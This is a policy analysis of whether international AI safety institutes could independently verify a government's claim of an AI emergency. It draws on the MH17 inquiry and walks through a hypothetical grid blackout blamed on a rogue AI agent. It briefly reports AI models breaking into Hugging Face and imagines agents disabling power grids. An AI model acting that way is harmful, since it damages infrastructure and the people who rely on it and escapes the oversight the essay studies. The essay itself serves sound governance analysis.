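The best argument for using the network is that one government would find it hard to steer several institutes at once. A prime minister can pressure a directorate in the Cabinet Office, but has much less influence over officials in Singapore, Brussels and Nairobi. If institutes under different political control tested the same claim and reached the same answer, the public would have a good reason to believe them. If they disagreed, people would learn that the evidence was weaker than the government had implied.

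Members could examine a claim without unanimous agreement. Singapore and South Korea, for example, could examine a British claim without waiting for the coordinator's approval. Neither depends on the British government for its budget, and both have tested agents before. They could announce their methods in advance, work separately, and compare results only after each had written them down. In the joint exercises so far, members have mostly divided up the work or discussed it as they went along, which is efficient but makes their agreement weaker evidence that the results are correct.

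However, few members could do this for a serious cyberattack. Only three ran the hacking tests in 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that its office was one of them. Among the other members, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and Canada assessed answers in Farsi and Telugu, which would help if an AI system had deceived people in those languages. If the emergency were an attack on a power grid, a few members would do most of the work for a report issued in the name of all ten.

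The network's membership is another weakness. China is the most important absentee because it has the strongest AI industry outside the United States and its open-weight models are used around the world. A government could plausibly blame an attack on one of these models. The network's members could test the model's abilities without Chinese help. But if the attacker had used a Chinese company's online service, that company would hold the logs, and no member could demand them. China would also have grounds to reject a verdict from a group of mostly American allies, one of which says it takes part to counter authoritarian influence.

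China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. Researchers also meet outside the network. Singapore held an international exchange on AI safety in May 2026, and the report that followed, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus* (2026), lists people from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei alongside one from Japan's institute. Such contacts could help Chinese and Western experts agree on what counts as good evidence, but they would not oblige a Chinese company to hand over its records.

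The network also has no members from Latin America or the Middle East, and Kenya is its only African member. India is not a member either, although members planned to meet there in February 2026. If Brazil's government announced an AI emergency, the network would have no member there to approach the grid operator, and Brazilians might not welcome a ruling from ten governments that had never invited theirs to join.

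The members' dependence on the United States is probably the most serious problem. The network has so far avoided this problem by using mainly open models in its joint tests. Investigating an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face would require a model and logs that only an American developer holds, and most members would need that developer's consent to see them.

Institutes that got their evidence from one company would also be less independent of each other than they looked. If OpenAI gave five of them the same incomplete logs, all five might work carefully and reach the same wrong conclusion. Separate tests can expose a mistake in one institute's software, as they did for Singapore in 2024, but they cannot restore missing log entries. To find the missing entries, the institutes would have to compare the developer's logs with records from the victim, which the government claiming the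 emergency may hold.

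## The MH17 inquiry: how national investigators handled a disputed claim

Unlike the AI network, civil aviation has agreed rules for joint investigations. The loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 tested those rules during a war. On 17 July 2014 the Boeing 777, flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, crashed in eastern Ukraine on farmland held by Russia-backed separatists. All 298 people on board died, 193 of them Dutch. Ukraine blamed a missile fired by the separatists. Four days later, Russia's defence ministry suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet had been close to the airliner.

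Ukraine and Russia both had an obvious interest in the findings, and both held some of the evidence. The Dutch Safety Board, the official accident investigator of a third country, conducted the inquiry. It established what had destroyed the aircraft, but Russia has never accepted its account.

### The rules of Annex 13

The Chicago Convention of 1944 is the main treaty on international civil aviation. Its Annex 13 sets the rules for investigating accidents, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains them. The tenth edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), applied in 2014.

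The country where an aircraft crashes must investigate, but it may delegate the investigation to another country with that country's agreement. The country that registered the aircraft, the airline's home country, and the countries of the companies that designed and assembled the aircraft all have a right to take part. Any country that supplies information, facilities or experts at the investigators' request gains the same right, though the lead country may limit its role.

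Each participating country appoints an *accredited representative*, who can examine the wreckage, attend the reading of the flight recorders and join discussions about causes. In return, representatives must share all the relevant information they have, and may not reveal the inquiry's progress without the lead country's consent. A country that has only lost citizens can do no more than send an expert to visit the site, see facts cleared for public release and receive the final report. The Netherlands started with only this status, although it had lost more people than any other country.

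The only purpose of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent further accidents. Investigators do not assign blame, and they must keep their work separate from any court case. Witness statements and cockpit recordings normally stay out of other proceedings, because people who fear prosecution may stop talking to investigators.

The Annex sets strict rules on evidence. The country where the crash happened must protect the wreckage from damage, theft and unauthorised visitors. The lead investigator must have control over the wreckage and recorders and "unhampered access" to them. Any other country must supply relevant information on request, but the Annex sets no penalty for refusing.

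A preliminary report is due within 30 days, though the lead country may keep it confidential, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The participating countries get 60 days to comment on a draft of the final report. The lead country must either include the substance of their comments in the report or, if those countries prefer, attach the comments. The final report should come out within 12 months if possible. If it doesn't, the lead country must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the crash.

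The rule on comments would suit the AI institutes particularly well, because a government that disagrees can put its objections in the report but can't stop the others from publishing.

### An inquiry without a crash site

Ukraine's accident investigators opened an inquiry on the day of the crash and handed it to the Dutch in writing on 23 July. Ukraine had good reasons to hand it over. It was fighting in the war, its army had anti-aircraft missiles, and its air traffic controllers had been guiding the flight. A Ukrainian report blaming the separatists would therefore have convinced few people who did not already blame them.

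The agreement gave the Board legal control of the inquiry but not of the crash site. Ukrainian investigators made a few short visits and took photographs, and a Malaysian team went on its own initiative, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Preliminary report Crash involving Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777-200 flight MH17* (2014). The Board's investigators worked from Kyiv for three weeks and then went home. On 21 July the UN Security Council, including Russia, had voted unanimously for a full and independent international investigation. A week later the Netherlands and Ukraine signed a treaty on a mission to protect the investigators (*Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and Ukraine*, Tractatenblad, 2014), but Ukraine did not control the land around the site and could not guarantee anyone's safety there.

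Local arrangements remained fragile for months. In November, DutchNews.nl (2014) reported that a Dutch team was ready to start recovering the wreckage but, for unclear reasons, had no agreement with "the Ukrainians". Recovery began on 16 November, four months after the crash.

The flight recorders reached the investigators much sooner, but their chain of custody was weak. Armed men had taken them from the site, and separatist leaders handed them to Malaysian officials in Donetsk on 21 July. British specialists then read the recorders in Farnborough and found no sign of tampering.

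The Board published its preliminary report on 9 September, 54 days after the crash. It had sent a draft to the representatives of Malaysia, Ukraine, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia, and all six had replied. The report described a normal flight with no distress call. The crew acknowledged their last instruction at 13:19:56 UTC, and both recorders stopped seven seconds later. Photographs suggested that a large number of fast-moving objects had pierced the front of the aircraft from outside, but the Board did not yet attribute the damage to a missile.

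Governments did not wait for the inquiry's findings. On 28 July a Ukrainian official announced that data from the flight recorders pointed to shrapnel from a rocket, although Annex 13 forbids participants to reveal findings without consent. Three days later the EU imposed broad economic sanctions on Russia over the whole conflict in Ukraine. The crash had helped persuade reluctant member states to support them.

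### A warhead, but no culprit

The Board published its final report on 13 October 2015, almost 15 months after the crash. It concluded that a 9N314M warhead had exploded just outside the left side of the cockpit. The warhead belongs to the Buk, a Russian-made surface-to-air missile system.

The Dutch Safety Board announced that only a Buk missile could explain the combined evidence. The cockpit microphones had picked up a bang lasting about two thousandths of a second, and differences in when it reached each microphone showed that the explosion was outside the aircraft, above and to the left. Investigators found metal fragments in the wreckage and in the bodies of the crew, some of them shaped like bow ties, a shape used in Buk warheads. They also compared the damage with computer simulations, which placed the launch within an area of 320 square kilometres.

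The Board went no further, because finding the exact launch site was outside its mandate. That was a job for a criminal inquiry by Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine, which at times had up to 200 people working on it, according to Scoop's *JIT*. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russian men and a Ukrainian man, in their absence, of murder.

The division of labour was less clear than it sounds. Kuipers, Verolme and Muller point out in *Lessons from the MH17 transboundary disaster investigation* that the circumstances suggested criminal intent from the start, whereas Annex 13 exists to prevent accidents. (Muller was a member of the Board.) Readers could also infer who was probably responsible by comparing the launch area with the front line on a map. Leaving out the culprit's name probably made it easier for so many countries to take part, but it could not make the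 finding politically neutral.

### What Russia disputed

Russia took part in the inquiry and then rejected its result. The Board's chairman, Tjibbe Joustra, acknowledged at the launch that Russia disputed the type of missile, according to Egypt Independent's *Flight MH17 shot down over Ukraine by Russian-built Buk missile*. City A.M. reported that Russia also said fighters in the area had no access to Buk systems at the time. On the same day, Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, presented its own study and blamed an older version of the missile, fired from near a village that Russia said Ukrainian troops controlled.

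The disagreement had still narrowed. In July 2014 Russian officials had suggested that a fighter jet was responsible. By October 2015 the missile's manufacturer agreed that a Buk had destroyed the aircraft, and the dispute was over which version was used and where it was launched. A careful inquiry can evidently rule out some explanations even for people who reject its conclusion.

The dispute over radar was harder to settle. Russia gave the Dutch Safety Board pictures of its radar screens but not the underlying data, which it said it had not needed to keep because the crash happened outside its territory. Dutch ministers told the lower house of parliament that every ICAO member had a treaty duty to keep such data available to investigators. In September 2016, 11 months after the Board published its report, Russia's defence ministry announced that it had found the original data and that they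 showed no missile coming from separatist territory.

Establishing formal responsibility took even longer. The Netherlands and Australia brought a case against Russia before ICAO's governing Council in 2022, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). On 12 May 2025 the Council found their claims well founded in fact and in law, its first ruling on the merits of a dispute between member states, ICAO (2025) announced. The Council found that Russia had breached Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which bars the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The UK Government's *MH17* describes "a clear majority" for the decision. Because the Council consists of government representatives, Russia could call the vote political. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September.

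### What gave the Board its standing

The Dutch Safety Board's independence comes from the Kingdom Act that established it. When members of the Dutch lower house asked whether the government had given permission for the inquiry, ministers said it had not, because the Board works independently under that act and the Chicago Convention. No AI institute in the network could claim the same legal independence. The act also lets the Board's investigators enter premises, take evidence and demand information, and people in the Netherlands must cooperate. The Board's *Questions and answers concerning the investigation into flight MH17* explains that the act restricts the release of investigation material, so outsiders can read the Board's reasoning but can't recheck all of its evidence.

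The Board was legally independent, and it was willing to criticise a friendly government. It found that Ukraine, which had delegated the inquiry to it, had had sufficient reason to close its airspace before the crash. On the day of the crash, 160 airliners crossed the area before the airspace was closed. Ukraine's foreign minister, Pavlo Klimkin, defended the decision to keep the airspace open but still called the report "fully unbiased and transparent", KSL reported. The Board also investigated why Dutch relatives had waited two to four days for official confirmation that their family members were on board. A sceptic could reply that the Board found that the Netherlands had no duty to warn the airline about the route, and that a Dutch body investigating the deaths of 193 Dutch people was not detached from the case.

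Foreign participation helped to answer that doubt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary of the case records that specialists from the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and several other countries assisted the inquiry, and that Australia's investigators confirmed the Board had considered comments on its draft. A Dutch cover-up would have needed the silence of several foreign agencies, including Russia's, which had strong reason to expose it.

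The Board also wanted to know whether the Dutch intelligence services had been aware of a danger to airliners. Their files were secret, so the Board asked the services' oversight committee, which had the necessary clearance, to examine them. The committee published its conclusion that the services had known of no specific threat. An AI institute could ask for the same kind of check on a ministry's classified logs if its country has an oversight body with the skill to read them.

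| Test | Dutch Safety Board on MH17 | AI network |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Met, once Ukraine had delegated the inquiry | Not met: no member has a duty to investigate |
| Access | Partly met: strong powers at home, none at the crash site or in Russia | Partly met: mostly by consent, except for the Commission's powers over developers |
| Competence | Met, with foreign help | Partly met: a few members have most of the skill |
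| Speed | Not met: 54 days for first findings, 15 months for the cause | Not met: no procedure for a joint finding |
| Independence | Met in law, though most victims were Dutch | Partly met: members can check one another's governments, but not their own |
| Publication | Met: other countries could comment but not veto | Not met: no right to publish over a government's objection |

The Dutch Safety Board's advantages over the UK institute were mostly legal. The institute probably knows as much about AI agents as the Board knew about missiles, but the Board did not need a minister's approval to start work or to publish.

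### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody could deny that MH17 had crashed, and investigators had physical evidence, such as a bow-tie-shaped fragment in a pilot's body, that was very hard to fake and would not change during a long diplomatic dispute. With a claimed AI emergency, the first dispute may be over whether an AI system was involved at all. There may be no wreckage to examine, and an AI agent's owner can edit or withhold its logs.

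Airliners must also carry flight recorders, which are built to survive a crash and which investigators in many countries can read. No international rule requires an AI agent to carry anything similar. The closest thing to an agent's log in the MH17 case was Russia's radar data, a digital record held by an interested party. The Board got less from this source than from any other.

It is also unclear which country would lead an AI inquiry. A plane crashes in one place, but an AI agent might run on servers in California, take orders from someone in Singapore and attack a power grid in Kenya. If the country where the harm occurred led the inquiry, as under Annex 13, the government claiming the emergency would be investigating its own claim. Ukraine avoided this problem by delegating the MH17 inquiry to the Netherlands. It wanted the world to believe the result and could not reach the crash site.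 A government that already has the logs and wants new powers would have less reason to delegate.

The biggest difference is time. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for example, emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Members of Parliament would have voted long before investigators could produce reports like those on MH17, which took 54 days for the preliminary report and 15 months for the final one.

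Some of that delay was avoidable. The recorders were in Farnborough within a week of the crash, and Annex 13 encourages the lead country to release established facts early. By the end of July 2014 the Board could probably have announced that the flight had been normal until both recordings stopped without warning. That would have cast doubt on a gradual mechanical failure while governments were still deciding what to do, though it would not have identified a missile.

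## One claimed emergency followed through the present system

Suppose that on a winter afternoon part of northern England loses electricity. By evening the British government has announced that a rogue AI agent, running on an American company's model, disabled the grid, and ministers have taken emergency powers. Governments, companies and institutes have already taken some of the steps in this scenario during real incidents. The other steps are inferred from what each body is allowed to do.

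### What British ministers must show

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* sets three conditions for emergency regulations. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it, and the need for them must be urgent. The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can act alone if involving him would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them must also declare that they are proportionate and compatible with human rights law.

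None of this requires proof of what caused the blackout, because the Act counts a disrupted energy supply as a possible emergency whether an AI agent, a criminal gang or a fallen cable is to blame. The claim about AI matters for the second condition, because a ban on using a particular AI model is necessary only if that model was responsible and is still dangerous, whereas rationing electricity makes sense after any blackout.

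Ministers make their declaration to Parliament, which has seven days from receiving the regulations to approve them. A court can also strike down the regulations. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act, so there is little precedent for how closely anyone would examine such a declaration.

### From the first hour to the first month in Britain

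In the first hour, the grid's operators have nearly all the evidence. They can call the NCSC, and the NCSC or a minister can call the UK institute. The institute's directors can offer help but can't require anyone to accept it. Without anyone's consent, they can use only their own earlier tests of the model and the version that any customer can buy. That might be enough for them to tell ministers whether such an attack is plausible. All of this is inference, because the government has never said whether anyone called the institute after the DWP attack.

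On the first day, the most useful thing the institute could do is ask the developer to preserve its logs. If the developer deletes logs after 30 days and the agent spent three weeks inside the network before the blackout, the earliest records will start to disappear nine days after the blackout. OpenAI's public admission that its models had broken into Hugging Face is some precedent for a developer cooperating, though nobody was using emergency powers against OpenAI at the time.

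The White House could also ask the developer to show its logs to American agencies first, as it did with new models in September. That interruption lasted 17 days, longer than the seven days Parliament has to vote on the regulations.

Meanwhile, the government has already made its announcement. There is precedent for making such a claim before any evidence is published. Burnham blamed AI for the DWP attack within four days, without naming the agency behind the assessment. A minister could also stop the institute from publishing a contrary view, because its staff are civil servants, who are not allowed to release official information without authority.

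During the first week, MPs and peers have to decide whether to approve the regulations. With the full logs, the institute could probably give them a provisional finding in time, since it published its first account of its own July incident within a week. Without them, it could say little more than it could in the first hour.

A real blackout shows how long the wait might be. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. The next day, the Spanish grid operator ruled out a cyberattack, but Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez did not. His government's report took seven weeks and found no evidence of an attack. The operator was right, but a parliament voting in the first week would have had to decide whether to believe it without that report.

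MPs could try to question the institute directly, but on 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

Parliament has a better option under the Act, which lets the two Houses amend emergency regulations as well as reject them. The regulations can give powers to any person they name, so Parliament could amend them to let the institute demand logs from any company within reach of British law. A duty to publish the findings might be harder to justify, because regulations may deal only with the emergency and its effects. Nobody has tried this, and a government with a large majority could block it. But such an amendment could give the institute legal access to evidence within days, which an ordinary bill is unlikely to do.

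Partner institutes could help by then. Australia and Canada might see the intelligence behind the claim, and Singapore could test the public version of the model. The EU's AI Office would be the most useful because it could demand the developer's logs if the company sold the model in the EU. It might not be able to share those logs with the UK, but it could announce whether they supported the British account. No member has ever done this for another, so this is also inference.

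By the end of the first month, the regulations have lapsed, though ministers can make new ones. The institute took 87 days to publish its full study of the July incident. If it took as long to explain the blackout, it would publish its explanation shortly before a third set of regulations lapsed.

### The same claim in Washington

Now suppose the blackout happens in the American Midwest and the president declares a national emergency that evening. The *National Emergencies Act*, available on govinfo, lets him do so without defining an emergency or requiring evidence of one. He must send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. *National Emergency Powers*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that he must also specify which statutory powers he intends to use.

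Those other statutes do set conditions, and some depend on what the AI system did. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary give orders to grid operators for up to 15 days at a time once the president identifies a "grid security emergency". A cyberattack qualifies only if it is a "malicious act", and lawyers could argue about whether an agent that nobody directed can act maliciously. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use to block transactions and freeze assets, applies only to threats that come largely from abroad. A president who wanted to use it would have a legal reason to say that foreigners were directing the agent, and outsiders could hardly check that claim without the agent's logs.

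No one is required to tell the US centre about the blackout, but the White House or the commerce secretary could bring the centre in immediately. Without consent, the centre could use only its own past evaluations and any model it could buy or download, unless the FBI shared logs it had obtained with a warrant.

In both precedents for the first day, the government responded before explaining its evidence. In October, the Super Intelligence Force called Anthropic's incidents "fraudulent" on the day it learned of them. In June, the administration had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't immediately tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone and negotiated privately with the government for 18 days before reaching an agreement, according to CyberScoop. The Washington Post reports that lawmakers then asked what analysis officials had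 done before imposing the controls.

The episode shows that the US government can act against a model before facing questions about its evidence, though the administration may have had good security reasons, as the lawmakers acknowledged. In August, senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy within 30 days (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). If they sent a similar letter about the blackout, the answer would be due a month later.

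Congress has no deadline for approving the emergency, which continues unless someone ends it. In Britain, emergency regulations end unless Parliament votes to keep them. Congress passed the Act in 1976 to limit presidents who might misuse such powers, according to *Senate Report 118-316*. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* explains that if a member introduces a resolution to end an emergency, committees have 15 days to report it. The president can veto the resolution, as Donald Trump did twice in 2019 over his emergency at the Mexican border.

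A lawsuit might be the quickest way to put the evidence before a neutral judge. Courts can review a president's use of emergency powers, though they have usually asked whether a statute allows the action rather than whether the emergency is real. A developer challenging an order to shut down its model could submit its own logs as evidence. But it might prefer to settle privately, as Anthropic did in June.

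After a week, the centre might have a finding that the White House would not let it publish. The reported pause in its public reports in June is a precedent. The UK institute could test the model only if it already had access or the developer was willing to annoy the president. The European Commission could again demand the logs, but the White House might tell the company to refuse, and nobody knows which government the company would obey. An American emergency can also last a year without a fresh decision, far longer than a British one, and the president can renew it.

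### When the claimant changes

The institutes would do much better if a company made the claim. Suppose an American developer announces that thieves used a stolen copy of its model to disable the British grid. It asks governments to block every copy and restrict rival models that anyone can download. The claim may be true, but it would also excuse the developer's poor security and hurt its competitors.

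In this case the British government has no version of events to defend and could give the grid's records to the UK institute on the first day. The institute could compare them with the developer's evidence of the theft. If the developer refused to provide any, the institute could report the refusal, and the Commission might be able to demand the evidence. The developer's best way to block publication would be to invoke the confidentiality terms in its agreement with the institute, but these should not cover the grid's records.

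METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in September that OpenAI had invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026), the investigators may publicise some findings, such as those about catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements stop them from discussing other parts of the work. An institute that also had the victim's logs would depend less on OpenAI's permission.

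A government that denies a real incident is much harder to check. Suppose a ministry uses an agent built on an American model to balance electricity supply and demand, and the agent shuts down part of the grid. The government blames a faulty transformer. Anyone can see the blackout, but the government controls the evidence of what caused it. It makes no claim about AI and uses no special powers over AI companies, so there is little to prompt an inquiry, and its own institute is unlikely to start one.

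The developer might know the truth, but would be reluctant to embarrass a customer. In the EU, it would probably still have to tell the AI Office. In Britain, Japan or Kenya, it would have no equivalent duty to give the evidence to an institute. Partner institutes could show that the model was capable of such a mistake, but a government could reply that the transformer was faulty anyway.

| Who speaks | Best evidence open to institutes | Who could block publication | Most useful partner |
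|---|---|---|---|
| British government, claiming an attack | Grid records, if ministers share them, and logs the developer volunteers | Ministers | AI Office |
| US government, claiming an attack | Logs the FBI or the White House chooses to share | White House | AI Office |
| US developer, claiming a theft | Grid records from the British government | The developer, for its own confidential material | UK institute |
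| Government denying an AI incident | A developer's report, mainly in the EU | The government, over its own institute | AI Office, if a member state is denying it |

The network is thus most useful when a company makes the claim and least useful when a government conceals an incident outside the EU. When a government makes the claim, the network's usefulness depends largely on whether the EU can get the logs and is willing to say what they show.

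### Repairs proposed in Britain

An Act of Parliament could give the UK institute the legal access it lacks on the first day of a claimed emergency. Radmore reports in *Government responds on governance of AI* that the government once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. By October 2025, ministers were less keen on giving it binding powers. Asked about such powers, Liz Lloyd, then a government whip, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). That argument is good for ordinary products, since an energy regulator understands power companies better than the institute does. It is weaker for an agent that attacks the grid from outside, because the main evidence would be the agent's logs.

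The parliamentary committee that had struggled to arrange a meeting, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argued for new law on 18 November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI law, including the absence of statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop deployment. The committee points out that companies cooperating voluntarily may not disclose incidents, or act when their own safety assessments differ from the government's.

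In the blackout case, compulsory reporting would help in the first hours, and access to the model during the first week. A power to stop deployment would give ministers another remedy, but they would still need to know whether they had identified the right model. The committee notes that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, so a British order might not produce the logs.

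Whom the institute answered to under the new law would matter just as much. The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. That is sensible for policy, but an institute that still reported to ministers could not safely contradict them about a blackout. Britain already has a model for a more independent office in the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. Its head is an officer of the House of Commons and reports to Parliament.

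The government's new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which appeared in October, offers a faster but narrower fix. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The clause would cover a case in which a ministry's or grid operator's own agent failed, but perhaps not one in which an outside attacker used a model that no British energy company had bought.

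Smith objects that the government introduced such broad powers at the last main stage for amendments, with only one real chance to debate them. She also warns of delays in getting new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies already delay or withhold 7% of releases in Britain, compared with 11% in the EU. Her objection about scrutiny is stronger here, because ministers could use the same powers to act on a claim and to control the evidence for it.

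Members of the House of Lords want to go further and create emergency powers, such as an AI "kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). Such powers could stop a real attack sooner, but they would not help verify a claim and would make a false one more harmful. The government's plan, announced by the Cabinet Office in October, to look at how operators report near misses is more modest but would help an investigator, because an institute that had studied twenty failed intrusions by AI agents would have a better idea of what a successful one looks like in a grid's logs.

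### Repairs proposed in Washington

Two bills in Congress in 2024 would have given the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, a basis in law. Committees approved both the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House, but neither passed before that Congress ended. A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre. But both bills relied on voluntary work with companies, so the centre still could not have forced an unwilling developer to hand over the logs.

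On 7 October 2026, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who sponsored the Senate bill, published principles for AI legislation that include federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Six days later, she and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser.

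The two senators want the centre to have enough money and expertise to keep pace with frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They also want the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to be able to test models for serious security risks. This arrangement would suit a blackout well, because the department's laboratories employ people who understand power grids and the centre employs people who understand agents. Johnson adds that the senators want testing opened to universities and other qualified outsiders, which would reduce the reliance on auditors chosen by the companies.

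These changes would improve competence and speed, and outside testers might be freer to publish. But the letter asks the White House to strengthen bodies that answer to it, and more staff would not give the centre the right to tell Congress that the president was wrong about the grid.

In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that audits of AI models must be compulsory and independent, because under voluntary transparency companies decide how much to disclose. The coalition also asked Congress to leave strong state laws in place, in the letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). This matters for the blackout case because California's law is one of the few that require developers to report incidents. Audits would help mainly by checking before an emergency whether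 a developer kept usable logs.

### Alerts from Paris and oversight from the UN

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* of 9 November 2026, published by the Élysée, could help on the first day by spreading warnings between countries. In it, governments and companies "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and "AI control incidents", and say they want to agree on how to classify incidents. If that worked, Japan's institute might hear within hours that an agent had attacked the British grid, and could check whether the same model was behaving strangely in Japan.

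The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but it does not set up such a system. It mentions the AI network only as a way to make test methods and results easier to compare. The signatories also promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which could help institutes show how plausible an attack was.

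*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French campaign group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked effective enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Dutch ministry's list of nine countries includes four members of the network: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. By 23 November, Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, so the Call might help with an incident involving one of their models. However, a warning would still repeat the claimant's account until someone checked it.

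The signatories have promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees who want to report systemic risks. If a government denied an incident, an engineer at the developer could use one to reveal what the ministry's agent had done. But governments will run these channels, so the engineer might have to trust the government that was hiding the incident. A channel in another country would be safer.

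On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Speaking about the use of force, he also warned against letting AI become a "convenient alibi", and a false claim about a rogue agent might serve as one.

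Independent oversight would fix the weakest step in both the British and American cases, where a body checks its own government's claim. It could also serve countries outside the network. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting in July were joining international AI talks for the first time, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But a UN body would still need logs from American companies and grid records from governments, and the US government may not agree to provide either. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

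Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a switch to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said it had to be "a condition of the sale". A small country could use the same approach to get evidence without a treaty, by refusing to buy an AI system unless the developer agreed to preserve the system's logs and show them to an investigator of the buyer's choice. This would cover the ministry's own agent, but not an attacker who had bought the model elsewhere.

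### Giving institutes the job of investigating

Most of these proposals concern testing models, reporting incidents or stopping dangerous systems. The British government has come closest to assigning someone the work in the blackout case. In October Narayan promised "a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agentic AI", which the institute is helping to plan. But responding can conflict with investigating, because a response team may wipe an infected machine to restore power quickly, before an investigator can copy its contents.

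The argument for choosing the institutes is mainly practical, since they already have staff and working relations with developers. A new agency would take time to set up and would have to compete with the institutes and AI companies for the same few specialists.

Developers might share less with an institute that could later blame them for an accident. Aviation deals with this by keeping safety inquiries separate from court cases, and an AI law could do the same. Keeping investigations from crowding out testing would be harder, because the people who can replay an incident also test new models before release.

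Political control is the more serious objection, because a government can dismiss its investigators in the middle of an inquiry. In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts, to investigate major cyberattacks. In 2024 the board published a harsh report on Microsoft, blaming avoidable errors for a Chinese intrusion into government email. The board had no subpoena power and no founding statute. In January 2025, while it was investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies, the new administration dismissed its members. An AI institute in the same legal position could lose its investigators just as quickly in the week after a blackout.
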